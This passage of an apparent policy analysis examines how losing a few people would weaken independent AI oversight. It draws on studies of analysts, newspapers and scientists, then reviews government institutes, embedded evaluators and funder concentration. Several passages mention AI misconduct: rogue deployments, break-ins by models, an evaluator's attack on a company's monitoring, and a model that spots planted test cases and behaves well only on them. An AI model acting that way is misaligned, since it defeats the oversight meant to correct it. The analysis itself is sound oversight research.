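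If the original maintainer had left before anyone found the backdoor, a count of surviving projects might have included xz as a success, because the work was continuing and a capable new developer was doing most of it. Such a count does not measure whether the successor is honest.

An overworked benchmark developer or database editor could also accept help from someone with a hidden interest in the results. The harm would usually be smaller than with xz, because a biased score doesn't give anyone control of a computer. But the bias might be harder to detect, since people can honestly disagree about how to score a chatbot or whether an event counts as an incident. An evaluator with confidential data has even more reason to be careful about whom it lets in. METR's long hiring process makes it slower to replace people, but an organization might accept that delay to avoid a compromise like the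 one at xz.

### Why mergers of brokerage firms are useful evidence

Research on stock analysts provides better evidence than the software studies on whether companies behave worse when fewer people watch them, because the software studies only measure whether work continues. Stock analysts work for brokerage firms and forecast the profits of companies whose shares the brokers' clients might buy. Their forecasts tend to be too optimistic, partly because companies prefer to give business to banks whose analysts are positive about them. An earlier researcher also argued that optimism helps analysts get access to a company, a problem that AI evaluators also face.

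Simply comparing companies that many analysts cover with companies that few cover would be unreliable. Analysts tend to avoid companies they have nothing good to say about, so the number of analysts may reflect a company's quality as well as affect its behavior.

Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, avoided this problem by studying mergers between brokerage firms. If both firms have an analyst covering the same oil company, the merged firm usually needs only one. The oil company loses an analyst for reasons that have nothing to do with its own conduct. If forecasts then become more optimistic than those for similar companies that weren't affected, the loss of the analyst is probably the cause. The calculation is:

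Effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Suppose the average forecast error rises from 2.7% to 3.0% of the share price for the affected companies, and from 2.7% to 2.8% for similar companies. The estimated effect is 0.2 percentage points, because the other 0.1 would probably have happened anyway. These numbers are invented, but the study used the same method on 15 mergers between 1980 and 2005, which affected 948 stocks.

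On average, a stock lost about one analyst, and the forecasts became more optimistic by 0.13% of the share price. That is small beside the usual bias of about 2.7%, but the average hides a large difference between stocks with few analysts and stocks with many:

| Analysts before the merger | Increase in optimism, as a share of the stock price |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0.78% |
| 6 to 20 | 0.17% |
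| More than 20 | 0.03% (too small to distinguish from zero) |

Hong and Kacperczyk found almost the same increase in optimism when they looked only at analysts who worked for other brokers. These analysts' own jobs hadn't changed, but they became more favorable to a company after a competitor disappeared, so the increase wasn't simply the result of the merged firms firing their gloomier analysts.

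Hong and Kacperczyk suggest that each additional analyst makes it more likely that at least one will be willing to report bad news, which forces the others to report it too. Their example is Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst who warned in October 2007 that Citibank might go bankrupt. More than twenty analysts covered the bank, but others reported the same problems only after she did. Having more watchers therefore makes it more likely that one will be frank, even if most are not.

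### Did the companies behave worse?

Optimistic forecasts mislead investors but don't prove that managers have done anything wrong. In *Do analysts matter for governance?*, Chen, Harford and Lin (2015) studied managers' conduct and found that companies that lost analysts paid their chief executives more and made worse acquisitions. The study used closures of brokerage firms as well as mergers, since brokers mostly close because of their own business strategy.

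The sample covered 46 mergers and closures and 1,340 companies. In the year after a loss, chief executives' total pay rose by about 10.8% relative to pay at similar companies. When the affected companies announced acquisitions, their share prices did about 1.3 percentage points worse over five days. Investors also valued an extra dollar of these companies' cash at 33 cents less than before, presumably because they expected managers to waste more of it.

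As in the forecasting study, most of the effects came from companies that already had few analysts. At companies with about five, the value of an extra dollar of cash fell by 59 cents, or roughly a quarter. The result didn't change when Chen and colleagues excluded companies that started with only one or two. Oversight therefore seems to weaken well before the last overseer is lost, and the beta-factor model doesn't account for that harm.

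The evidence on pay is a little weaker than it looks. Part of the increase came from new stock options, which tie a chief executive's wealth to the company's future performance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that boards may have granted the options to make up for the lost scrutiny. The main results also cover only the first year, and other brokers may have replaced that scrutiny later.

Other checks can make up for some of the loss. Irani and Oesch (2013), in *Monitoring and Corporate Disclosure*, found that the quality of companies' financial reports fell after mergers reduced the number of analysts, and fell more where shareholders had weak rights. By analogy, losing an evaluator would probably matter less where the law requires audits than where all oversight is voluntary.

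Evidence also suggests that losing watchers can improve some kinds of behavior. In *Do Financial Analysts Influence Employee Treatment?*, Abdulsalam found that companies treated their employees significantly better after losing analysts. Analysts care mainly about profits, and companies under their scrutiny may neglect other things. AI evaluators could have a similar effect if a company concentrates on the risks they test and neglects others. This doesn't make losing evaluators good, but the effect depends on what they were pressing the company to do.

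AI evaluators resemble the analysts of thinly covered companies in some ways. Only a few organizations get inside access to a frontier AI company, and all of them rely on its goodwill. But analysts all forecast the same thing, and anyone can compare their forecasts with the profits the company later reports. AI evaluators often study different risks, and there may never be such a clear test of a warning about a rogue deployment. Losing one evaluator could therefore remove a whole type of check, which is worse than losing one of five similar forecasts.

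### What companies did after the local newspaper closed

Newspapers resemble the watchdogs that read AI companies' documents more than analysts do, because they can embarrass a company but can't fine it. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that in the three years after a daily newspaper closed, violations at large companies' local facilities, such as factories and shops, rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

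Heese and colleagues compared facilities in counties that had lost a newspaper with facilities elsewhere in the same state. Their data covered 33 closures and 26,450 violations between 2000 and 2017. More than half of the violations concerned workplace safety.

Newspaper closures are a less convincing natural experiment than brokerage mergers, because a failing local economy could both close a newspaper and lead struggling factories to cut corners. Heese and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. Violations rose mainly at facilities of large or much-reported companies, though a weak economy should have affected their less prominent neighbors too. Violations also rose after closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, which took classified advertising away from newspapers but had no obvious effect on factory safety.

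The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the effect. Facilities averaged only 0.16 violations a year, so most had none in any given year. The researchers added one to every figure so they could take logarithms, and with so many zeros this choice can change the size of the estimate a lot.

The study also counts only the violations that regulators detected. If the newspapers had been helping regulators find violations, regulators would have missed some after the papers closed, and the true increase would be larger than the study found. If an AI incident database closed, some failures could go unrecorded in the same way.

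The effect was concentrated in counties with only one local newspaper, which fits the results for thinly covered stocks. Violations rose even though government inspectors were still working in all of these counties and could fine a company whether or not a reporter had written about it. Few AI companies face anything like regular safety inspections, so losing their unofficial critics might matter more.

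### When a leading scientist dies

When a leading researcher is lost, their colleagues may also become less productive, even if they work elsewhere. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin (2010) studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5–8% and didn't recover.

The researchers excluded another 136 scientists because colleagues might have expected their deaths and prepared for them. They then compared the co-authors of the 112 with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators were still alive. The sample contained 5,267 pairs of a star and a co-author, about 47 per star.

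Azoulay and colleagues found that the decline was sharper for co-authors who worked on topics similar to the star's, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas. Unfinished joint projects don't seem to explain the decline, because close and recent collaborators didn't do significantly worse than the others. Losing a well-connected star also did no more damage than losing one with less influence over funding.

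If AI evaluation works the same way, the loss of a leading evaluator could make staff at other organizations less productive. But the deceased scientists were in roughly the top 5% of their profession, so the result is weak evidence about the loss of a typical employee. A researcher who moves from an evaluator to an AI company may also be able to keep talking to former colleagues, although a confidentiality agreement might limit what they can discuss.

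*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of 452 eminent scientists who died. After the deaths, publications in those fields by the scientists' former collaborators fell by 20.7%, but publications by everyone else rose by 8.6%. After five years, the increase offset the decline.

Many of the new contributors came from outside the star's field. They worked on its main topics but drew on more recent research and mostly didn't build on the star's work. Their papers were also especially likely to be among the most cited. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they didn't want to challenge someone so prominent, not because the star controlled grants or journals. After the star's death, however, fewer outsiders entered if the star's close collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication.

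A dominant AI evaluator might similarly discourage people from trying other methods. If METR stopped publishing its time horizon, someone might produce a better measure. Bak-Coleman found that the same names recur on evaluators' boards. This is a reason to watch for barriers like those in science, though it doesn't prove that anyone is keeping newcomers out.

But AI oversight might not recover in the same way. American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, and the government paid for much of their research. Only a few hundred people outside the AI companies specialize in testing frontier models, which leaves far fewer people in related work who could step in. Five years is also a very long time in AI, where even the gap of about half a year in METR's time-horizon chart mattered.

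### What was left of the Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse on social media, is a closer comparison because its work was also controversial. Stanford University set it up in 2019, and it worked with the University of Washington and others to track false claims about voting during the 2020 and 2022 American elections. Republicans in Congress accused the researchers of helping the government censor people and demanded their documents. Conservative activists also sued.

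The observatory's founding director stepped down in late 2023. In June 2024, the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding the group down and hadn't renewed its research director's contract. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory. It said the group's founding grants would soon run out but its work on child safety would continue. The university also said it was concerned about lawsuits and congressional investigations that discourage research.

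Some of the work survived. Research on child safety continued at Stanford under other leadership, as did the observatory's academic journal and annual conference. Researchers at the University of Washington kept studying election rumors during the 2024 campaign. But the election partnership didn't return, so no single team took over everything the observatory had done.

The effects of the political pressure are hard to separate from those of the expiring grants. Pressure can make fundraising harder, and a university may be less willing to replace a grant if the work keeps attracting lawsuits. The outcome still differs from that of OpenAI's subpoenas, after which Midas and Encode carried on. A large institution can afford lawyers that a three-person nonprofit can't, but it also has other interests to protect and may decide that one controversial project isn't worth the trouble.

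The same could happen to an AI oversight group at a university. Its less controversial work might continue in other departments while its criticism of particular companies stopped, and someone counting research groups might see little change.

### What makes recovery more likely?

Public materials allow someone else to continue the work, but they are not enough. Anyone could copy the code of the 315 software projects that lost their main developers, yet most of the projects didn't recover. The scientists' published papers were also public, but their co-authors' output stayed lower. METR's public code and data remove only one obstacle for a successor, who still has to want the job and know how to do it.

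Successors often already know the work. In 59% of the software projects that recovered, at least one of the new main developers had contributed before the old ones left. One of these developers told the researchers, "I was the only additional contributor on the project". Of those who described what had helped them, 41% mentioned friendly and active owners or members. The old maintainers can only give that kind of help while they are still around, so it makes sense to start training a successor before anyone plans to leave.

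New maintainers also needed permission to change the project. About a fifth of those who described their difficulties had struggled to get it, in some cases because the previous maintainers had disappeared. A project can avoid this by giving a second person access in advance, but the xz case shows that the project should choose someone whose identity and record it can check.

It also helps if somebody needs the work enough to do it or pay for it. More than half of the new software maintainers (53%) took over partly because they used the program themselves. Some said that a company's support made losing the original developers less of a threat. Only 16% said they wanted to save the project from ending, so goodwill alone may be a weak basis for recovery.

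Local newspapers had the opposite problem. Advertising brought in about 60% of their revenue, but many of the people who benefited from their scrutiny, such as workers in safer factories, didn't pay for it. When the advertisers left, those workers had no easy way to keep the newspaper open. AI companies and investors use METR's time horizons, so there would be some demand for a replacement if METR closed. Far fewer of them have a reason to pay someone to check whether OpenAI has kept its promises.

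These explanations are plausible, but the software survey can't show how much each factor matters. The researchers received only 33 replies, all from people whose projects had recovered, and they didn't survey developers who had considered taking over a project and decided against it. The project data don't settle the question either. Projects that recovered were about three years old when they lost their main developers, compared with four for the rest. They also had somewhat fewer contributors, so having many occasional contributors didn't guarantee that one would take over.

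## Where would losing a few people weaken oversight most?

The damage from losing a few people depends on how long it takes to replace them and whether anyone could do the missed work afterwards. If an incident database stopped for six months, a new editor could fill most of the gap from old news articles. An investigation inside a company can't always wait. OpenAI had already shut down the main model in the Hugging Face attack when outsiders came to study it, and a team that arrived a year later would probably find even less.

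This table ranks the five oversight functions by how much the public would probably lose if a few people left, with investigations inside companies as a separate row. The ranking is a judgement.

| Function, most serious loss first | Active providers | Replacement time (judgement) | Shared causes of failure (judgement) | Who could take over (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Investigating incidents inside companies | 2 (count) | A year or more | Company permission, one small pool of staff | Apollo Research, government institutes |
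| 2. Testing models | At least 8 (count) | 6 to 12 months | Company permission, shared funders, job offers | Other evaluators, but mostly within one specialty |
| 3. Writing and repairing benchmarks | At least 4 (count) | Days to rerun open tests, 6 months or more to write harder ones | Rising costs, models outgrowing many tests at once | Universities, AI companies |
| 4. Recording incidents | 4 (count) | 2 to 6 months | Part-time editors, reliance on the same news reports | AIAAIC, the OECD |
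| 5. Reading company documents | At least 6 (count) | Days for the best-known companies, months for others | Legal action by one company, shared funders | Reporters, other newsletters |
| 6. Finding flaws in released products | Many (judgement) | Days to weeks | Account bans, stricter terms of service | Other researchers, bounty hunters |

The counts depend on who qualifies as a provider. The two investigators are METR and Redwood, which supplied the Hugging Face team. The eight testers are the American and British government institutes and the six organizations that Anthropic or OpenAI had named as evaluators by the end of November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Accenture. The eight don't include others that test models, such as Irregular.

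Losing a few people would weaken investigations most, because so few people have done one and a newcomer would need a company's permission as well as the skill. METR is also examining the break-ins by Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, so one organization has worked on both of the year's best-known cases.

A ranking by truck factor would look quite different. The AI Incident Database would be near the top because one editor accounts for more than half of it, and METR would be much lower because it has dozens of staff. But the database would be easier to replace, since it is free to copy and similar records exist, while a successor to METR could not simply copy its access.

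The order also stays the same under fairly different guesses about how often people leave. If there is a 10% chance each year of losing all the investigators, and replacing them takes 12 months, the expected loss is 1.2 months a year. If flaw-finding had a 50% chance of stopping but recovered in two weeks, the expected loss would be about a week. The order of incident records and document reading is much less certain, and for anyone who expects California to enforce SB 53 vigorously, the reverse order is probably better.

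### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the best existing substitute. DSIT, the department that runs it, reports that AISI has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. But these agreements give it no legal power, so it depends on the companies' cooperation much as METR does. AISI is also close to the government of the day. According to AISI, its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, which probably helps it get the government's attention but could make it harder to publish something that would embarrass ministers.

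The American institute, the recently renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, with nothing left for computing. Including a temporary loan, IFP puts CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million, and it estimates that CAISI needs $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The White House requested $27 million for 2027.

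In April, CAISI's new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and CAISI has had no permanent director since.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. In June, after news reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop, Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let it continue (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Earlier that month, an executive order had directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Secret tests may help the government act, but people outside it won't learn about the risks from them.

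In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. Some people think this could bring CAISI more influence and money, while critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Either way, CAISI couldn't replace a public evaluator while it publishes nothing.

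The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers of the three. It alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The European Commission, which runs the office, can evaluate models, demand information from developers and impose sanctions, so it doesn't need a developer's invitation to examine a model.

The European Commission's AI Office has fewer specialists than its size suggests. Just over 40 of its more than 140 staff work in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people between them and expect about 40 more posts in 2027. That would bring the two units to about 111 people.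 A report by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Filling the posts may also take time. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office had about 125 staff but still no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. The office also promotes the European AI industry, which could conflict with strict enforcement.

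The office seems to have started using its powers. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that on 29 August 2026 the office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that it had issued no fines by early September. If the requests work, the office could get information that no nonprofit can demand, though it wouldn't necessarily publish what it learned.

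### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers, but only from 2028. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot in which the state may approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes both verifier schemes and objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, also lists California among the states that have adopted licensed verifiers.

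LawAI would prefer to make developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged the risk, and so would have a strong reason to be careful. But the insurer would still have to find people who can assess a frontier model, and it might well turn to METR.

Another California measure, AB 1405, is meant to create a public register of AI auditors. A register can help a regulator find auditors and deal with bad ones, but it can't teach an accountant to tell whether a model is cheating on a test, and the shortage is of people with that kind of skill. Fathom campaigns for private verification, but even its paper *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the field as young.

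### Evaluators inside the companies

Six METR staff began working inside Anthropic in October 2026, with company laptops, office space and about the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. If they think Anthropic has redacted too much, they can say so publicly.

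Anthropic has given six researchers at one organization, METR, employee-level access, the strongest any outside group is known to have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator and that METR is the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, in the bottom tier, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. That is sensible for security, but if two of the six left, any colleague who replaced them would start without knowing the material.

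Accenture, a large consulting firm, could supply many more people. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

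Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. Clubic's account of the same rules adds that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but the people running their joint business still have a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Accenture seems a better substitute in routine testing than in an investigation of something Anthropic would rather not discuss.

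OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators are narrower. Apollo, for instance, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such a purchase would leave one fewer outside provider, even if all of Goodfire's staff kept their jobs.

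Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have promised less. In September, they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the voluntary White House accord, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. By 8 November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the accord, according to the Associated Press. Until the companies name auditors and agree terms with them, the accord won't provide anyone to replace the people oversight now depends on. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Sean McGregor also works, aims to develop the practice of auditing frontier AI. That could make future auditors better and easier to train, but AVERI is not a ready substitute for METR.

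### Using a model to check its maker

AI tools can already take over some of the reading and labelling, but the best ones come from the companies under examination. Investigators can compare answers from several companies' models when the documents are public, but this is much harder with confidential records, because OpenAI is very unlikely to let Anthropic's model read its internal data. They could instead run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on OpenAI's own computers, though it might be less capable.

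Checking some of the model's work by hand helps less than it might seem. Suppose a model misreports ten of the roughly 1,300 agent records in the Hugging Face case, and a person checks ten records at random. The chance of picking at least one of the bad ones is:

1 − (1,290/1,300)¹⁰ ≈ 7%

A record of a million tokens is about 750,000 words and takes some 50 hours to read, so even ten are a lot to check. A better test would be to plant known examples of misbehavior in the records and see how many the model reports. This should expose a model that reads carelessly, but might not expose one that recognizes the planted examples and behaves well only on those.

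Dependence on AI tools can also create a new way for several evaluators to fail at once. If a company stopped giving them free use of its models, they could lose much of their reading capacity even if all their staff stayed.

### Will governments soon make small groups unimportant?

One view is that the dependence on small groups is temporary, and that money spent on them would be better spent on public institutions. Stein and colleagues examined nine auditing systems and found that public bodies were heavily involved where the risks were most critical, as in aviation safety and cybersecurity for nuclear power. They recommend that governments take a direct part in the AI tests that need the deepest access, and leave most other audits to private firms under public oversight. The EU already has legal powers, Britain has the staff, and American states are passing laws.

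The long-run prediction may be right. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the US or EU might need hundreds of employees, though they call the estimate rough and did not measure whether the systems they studied worked. Neither CAISI nor the EU's safety unit is close to that size. The first Illinois audits are at least 13 months away. By then, time horizons will have grown more than eightfold if they keep doubling every four months.

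New laws might not reduce the demand for small groups either. Leicht thinks the American government should send third-party evaluators into the companies, because the government lacks the expertise and its departments are still fighting over AI policy. A nonprofit could work for whichever department won. He also warns that the plan fails if there is only one such organization, and he thinks METR is the closest to being able to do the whole job. If he is right, such a law would make losing METR more serious for at least the next few years.

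CAISI's recent history is also a reason not to rely on a single government. Britain's AISI could continue if CAISI stopped, and nonprofits could continue if both stopped.

### Are small teams better anyway?

A small team has advantages. Six people form 15 pairs who need to keep each other informed, while sixty form 1,770. A company can also vet six outsiders and let them talk freely to its staff, which would be harder with sixty. METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring took one person, and the Hugging Face investigation took three. Qualified people are scarce, so an evaluator that grew quickly might have to hire weaker candidates.

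This argument for small teams is good when the task is to find a serious problem, but weaker when the task is to show that there isn't one. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In his experience, two auditors find real faults in the areas they have time to reach and learn little about the rest. Krell's work in security may give him an interest in larger audits, but the Hugging Face team did have to leave most of its reading to AI.

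The size of a team is also separate from the number of teams. Two teams of six, at different organizations with different funders, would keep most of the benefits of small teams. As the beta-factor example showed, a second provider can lower the risk a lot even if the two share some causes of failure. But a second team needs another six skilled people and the company's consent.

### Do evaluations reassure people falsely?

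Some critics believe AI safety would be better off with fewer evaluations. They argue that an evaluation can prevent harm only if someone acts on a bad result, and for most of the field's history no law has required companies to do so. They also object that evaluations leave outsiders to prove a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove it is safe. Evaluators need the companies' permission and often hire the companies' former staff, so they have reasons to be lenient. The public may also take an evaluator's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. If this is true, losing an evaluator might do little harm, and its staff and donors could campaign for stricter laws instead.

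Apollo Research concedes part of the argument in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too little access or their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions. A day earlier, Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the danger arose much earlier in development.

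But METR's main findings of 2026, about rogue deployments and Anthropic's pace, were not reassuring. Government testers have also found faults that developers fixed before release, which is useful even if nobody stopped a release. And the EU can now impose sanctions, so a bad result can have legal consequences.

Stock analysts' forecasts became more optimistic when there were fewer analysts, which suggests that losing AI evaluators could make false reassurance worse. If METR closed, AI companies would still publish system cards, but fewer people could contradict them.

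The criticism is strongest where a company chooses the questions and controls publication. Losing an evaluator that works on those terms might deprive the company of useful advice, but it would harm the public much less than losing one that can publish findings the company dislikes.

### Does a public comparison help attackers?

A list of weak points in AI oversight could help someone who wanted to weaken it, but a determined attacker could probably work out most of a comparison by function in a few days. METR lists its staff online, and the AI Incident Database publishes a table of its contributors. OpenAI identified seven critics to subpoena without such a list, and the hackers who targeted METR seemed to want money or access to models.

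Funders could also work out where losing a few people would weaken oversight most, but they have less reason to than attackers do. They usually assess one applicant at a time, so they may not notice that three applicants depend on permission from the same company or would recruit the same specialist. Funders would therefore probably learn more from a comparison across functions than attackers would.

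A more detailed report would help attackers, who would gain a great deal from knowing who holds the only password to a database, or which critic couldn't afford a lawyer. Funders sometimes need this information too, but they can ask for it privately. Leaving out names isn't always enough, because describing a job that only one person or group does still identifies them. Naming organizations that advertise their work does them little harm, but people who work alone need more care.

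Publishing a comparison of how much each oversight function would suffer from losing a few people seems better than keeping it secret, because funders are unlikely to pay to fix a problem they haven't heard of. Software flaws are usually kept secret for at most 90 days, but training a new team of investigators takes longer, so secrecy about a shortage of investigators would have no obvious end date. If funders don't use the comparison, publishing it may help only attackers.

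## What can funders do?

Most independent oversight of AI depends on donations, and much of the money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It mainly gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 list of donors on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. That was roughly 72% of the approximately $554 million given by the eight listed funders that made grants that year.

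That share is approximate. Some of the figures are guesses, some grants may appear twice, and the list covers all AI safety work, including research unrelated to checking companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter post, puts the share since 2017 at only 30–40%, but this estimate deserves little weight because the post gives the same total, $336 million, for AI safety funding since 2017 and for funding of all causes since 2011.

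Another way to express concentration is the effective number of funders:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one funder's share of the money. Two equal funders give N = 2, and a single funder gives N = 1. The bulletin's figures give N = 1.8 for 2025 and N = 2.6 for 2026, so the money is becoming less concentrated. The 2026 forecast includes about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. But the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so an evaluator of OpenAI's models may not want its money. Without that foundation, N for 2026 is about 2.1.

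Organizations that look separate can also depend on the same smaller funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million in recommended grants for its 2025 round, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies about $29 million of that as AI work. The recipients included METR, FAR.AI, SecureBio, Encode, SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Twelve people, including Zvi Mowshowitz, advised on the grants, which brings in a range of opinions, but all seven groups would lose a donor at once if Tallinn stopped giving.

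They wouldn't all suffer equally. The fund recommended $548,000 for METR, about 4% of its 2024 revenue. It recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which probably covers much of the cost of a project that one person mostly ran. So if AI Lab Watch has stopped, a lack of money is a less likely reason than it might seem.

### What the tax filings show about METR and Redwood

Redwood Research's income fell from $10.0 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, of which only $9,659 came from donations, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. A funder may have withdrawn, but the filings don't establish that. American charities generally record a firm multi-year pledge as income in the year they receive it, so a year of high income can be followed by one with almost none. Open Philanthropy, for example, once gave Redwood $10.7 million over 18 months.

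Redwood's donations averaged $8.8 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and its spending averaged $7.7 million. At the end of 2024 it had $6.5 million left, enough for more than two years at that year's rate of spending. Its spending had fallen from $12.6 million to $2.9 million, but these figures overstate the decline, because GrantExec's *Redwood Research Group Inc* shows that Redwood passed on $5.1 million to other organizations in 2023.

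The filings are better evidence of dependence on one donor. Open Philanthropy's 18-month grant and four earlier grants totaling $9.4 million make up about 57% of the donations Redwood reported over the four years. The dependence may be growing. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Few other donors could replace that funding, which at $35 million a year is 12 times what Redwood spent in 2024 and about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its recipients in 2025.

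METR has a much wider range of donors. It lists the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Britain's AI Security Institute and many others, and it earns a little from a contract with the EU's AI Office. The list doesn't give amounts, so one donor could still provide most of the money. But METR had thinner reserves than Redwood at the end of 2024. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows $5.4 million in net assets and $8.2 million in annual spending, or about eight months' reserves. METR's later funding commitments have probably fixed this, but having many donors doesn't by itself give an organization time to recover from a bad year.

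### Money from AI companies and their staff

METR doesn't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This rule could end up costing METR a lot of money. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's planned stock offering would make that wealth much easier to donate.

The rule, as METR summarizes it, covers employees but not investors. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and his money also supports SaferAI, which rates Anthropic's safety policies. According to the newsletter, SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, which is some evidence against favoritism. Readers should still know about the connection when they see that Anthropic ranks first.

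AI companies already fund some evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, along with several philanthropic donors. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research, SecureBio and FAR.AI among 11 recipients of more than $5 million. The Meridian Institute, a small outside organization, originally managed the fund, which kept the companies at a distance. That arrangement ended because the institute shut down. It announced its closure in June 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, which the four companies founded, took over the fund.

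Donations in company shares would add another shared cause of failure. A serious accident at Anthropic could cut the value of its shares just when outsiders most needed money to investigate. A donor could reduce this problem by selling the shares early and giving the cash to a fund whose managers choose the recipients without the donor's input. METR would still have to decide whether its rule allowed it to accept the money.

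### Would more large funders help?

In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) argues that a second large funder would be worth more than doubling the first. He thinks that if a group's main funder left, often no one else could take its place. He has sat in strategy meetings where organizations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars acknowledges that he would benefit if people followed his advice, since he advises donors and runs his own fund.

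Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) concedes that the funder was slow to expand its support for technical safety research, and that it was glad a smaller fund had already been supporting such work. A group that depends on Coefficient Giving may also depend on very few of its staff. To speed up decisions, Coefficient Giving now usually requires active approval from only one person besides the grant's main investigator. This lets it rescue a group quickly, but it also means that two people can decide whether the group survives.

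More funders would also make more mistakes. Lewars raises the unilateralist's curse, the danger that a harmful project needs only one over-optimistic backer. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of backing a harmful project and a 60% chance of backing a good one, and they decide independently. Going from one funder to five raises the harmful project's chance of getting money from 10% to 41%, but lowers the good project's chance of going unfunded from 40% to 1%. The trade seems worthwhile for most oversight work, since an unnecessary benchmark does little damage. But a careless evaluator with access to confidential models could do a lot of damage, so funders should consult each other before supporting evaluators who would have that access.

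Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source. Coefficient Giving points out that this can work like a matching grant, because each outside dollar lets the grantee accept roughly one more dollar from its main funder. If the main funder can provide at most a fraction c of the budget, each outside dollar unlocks:

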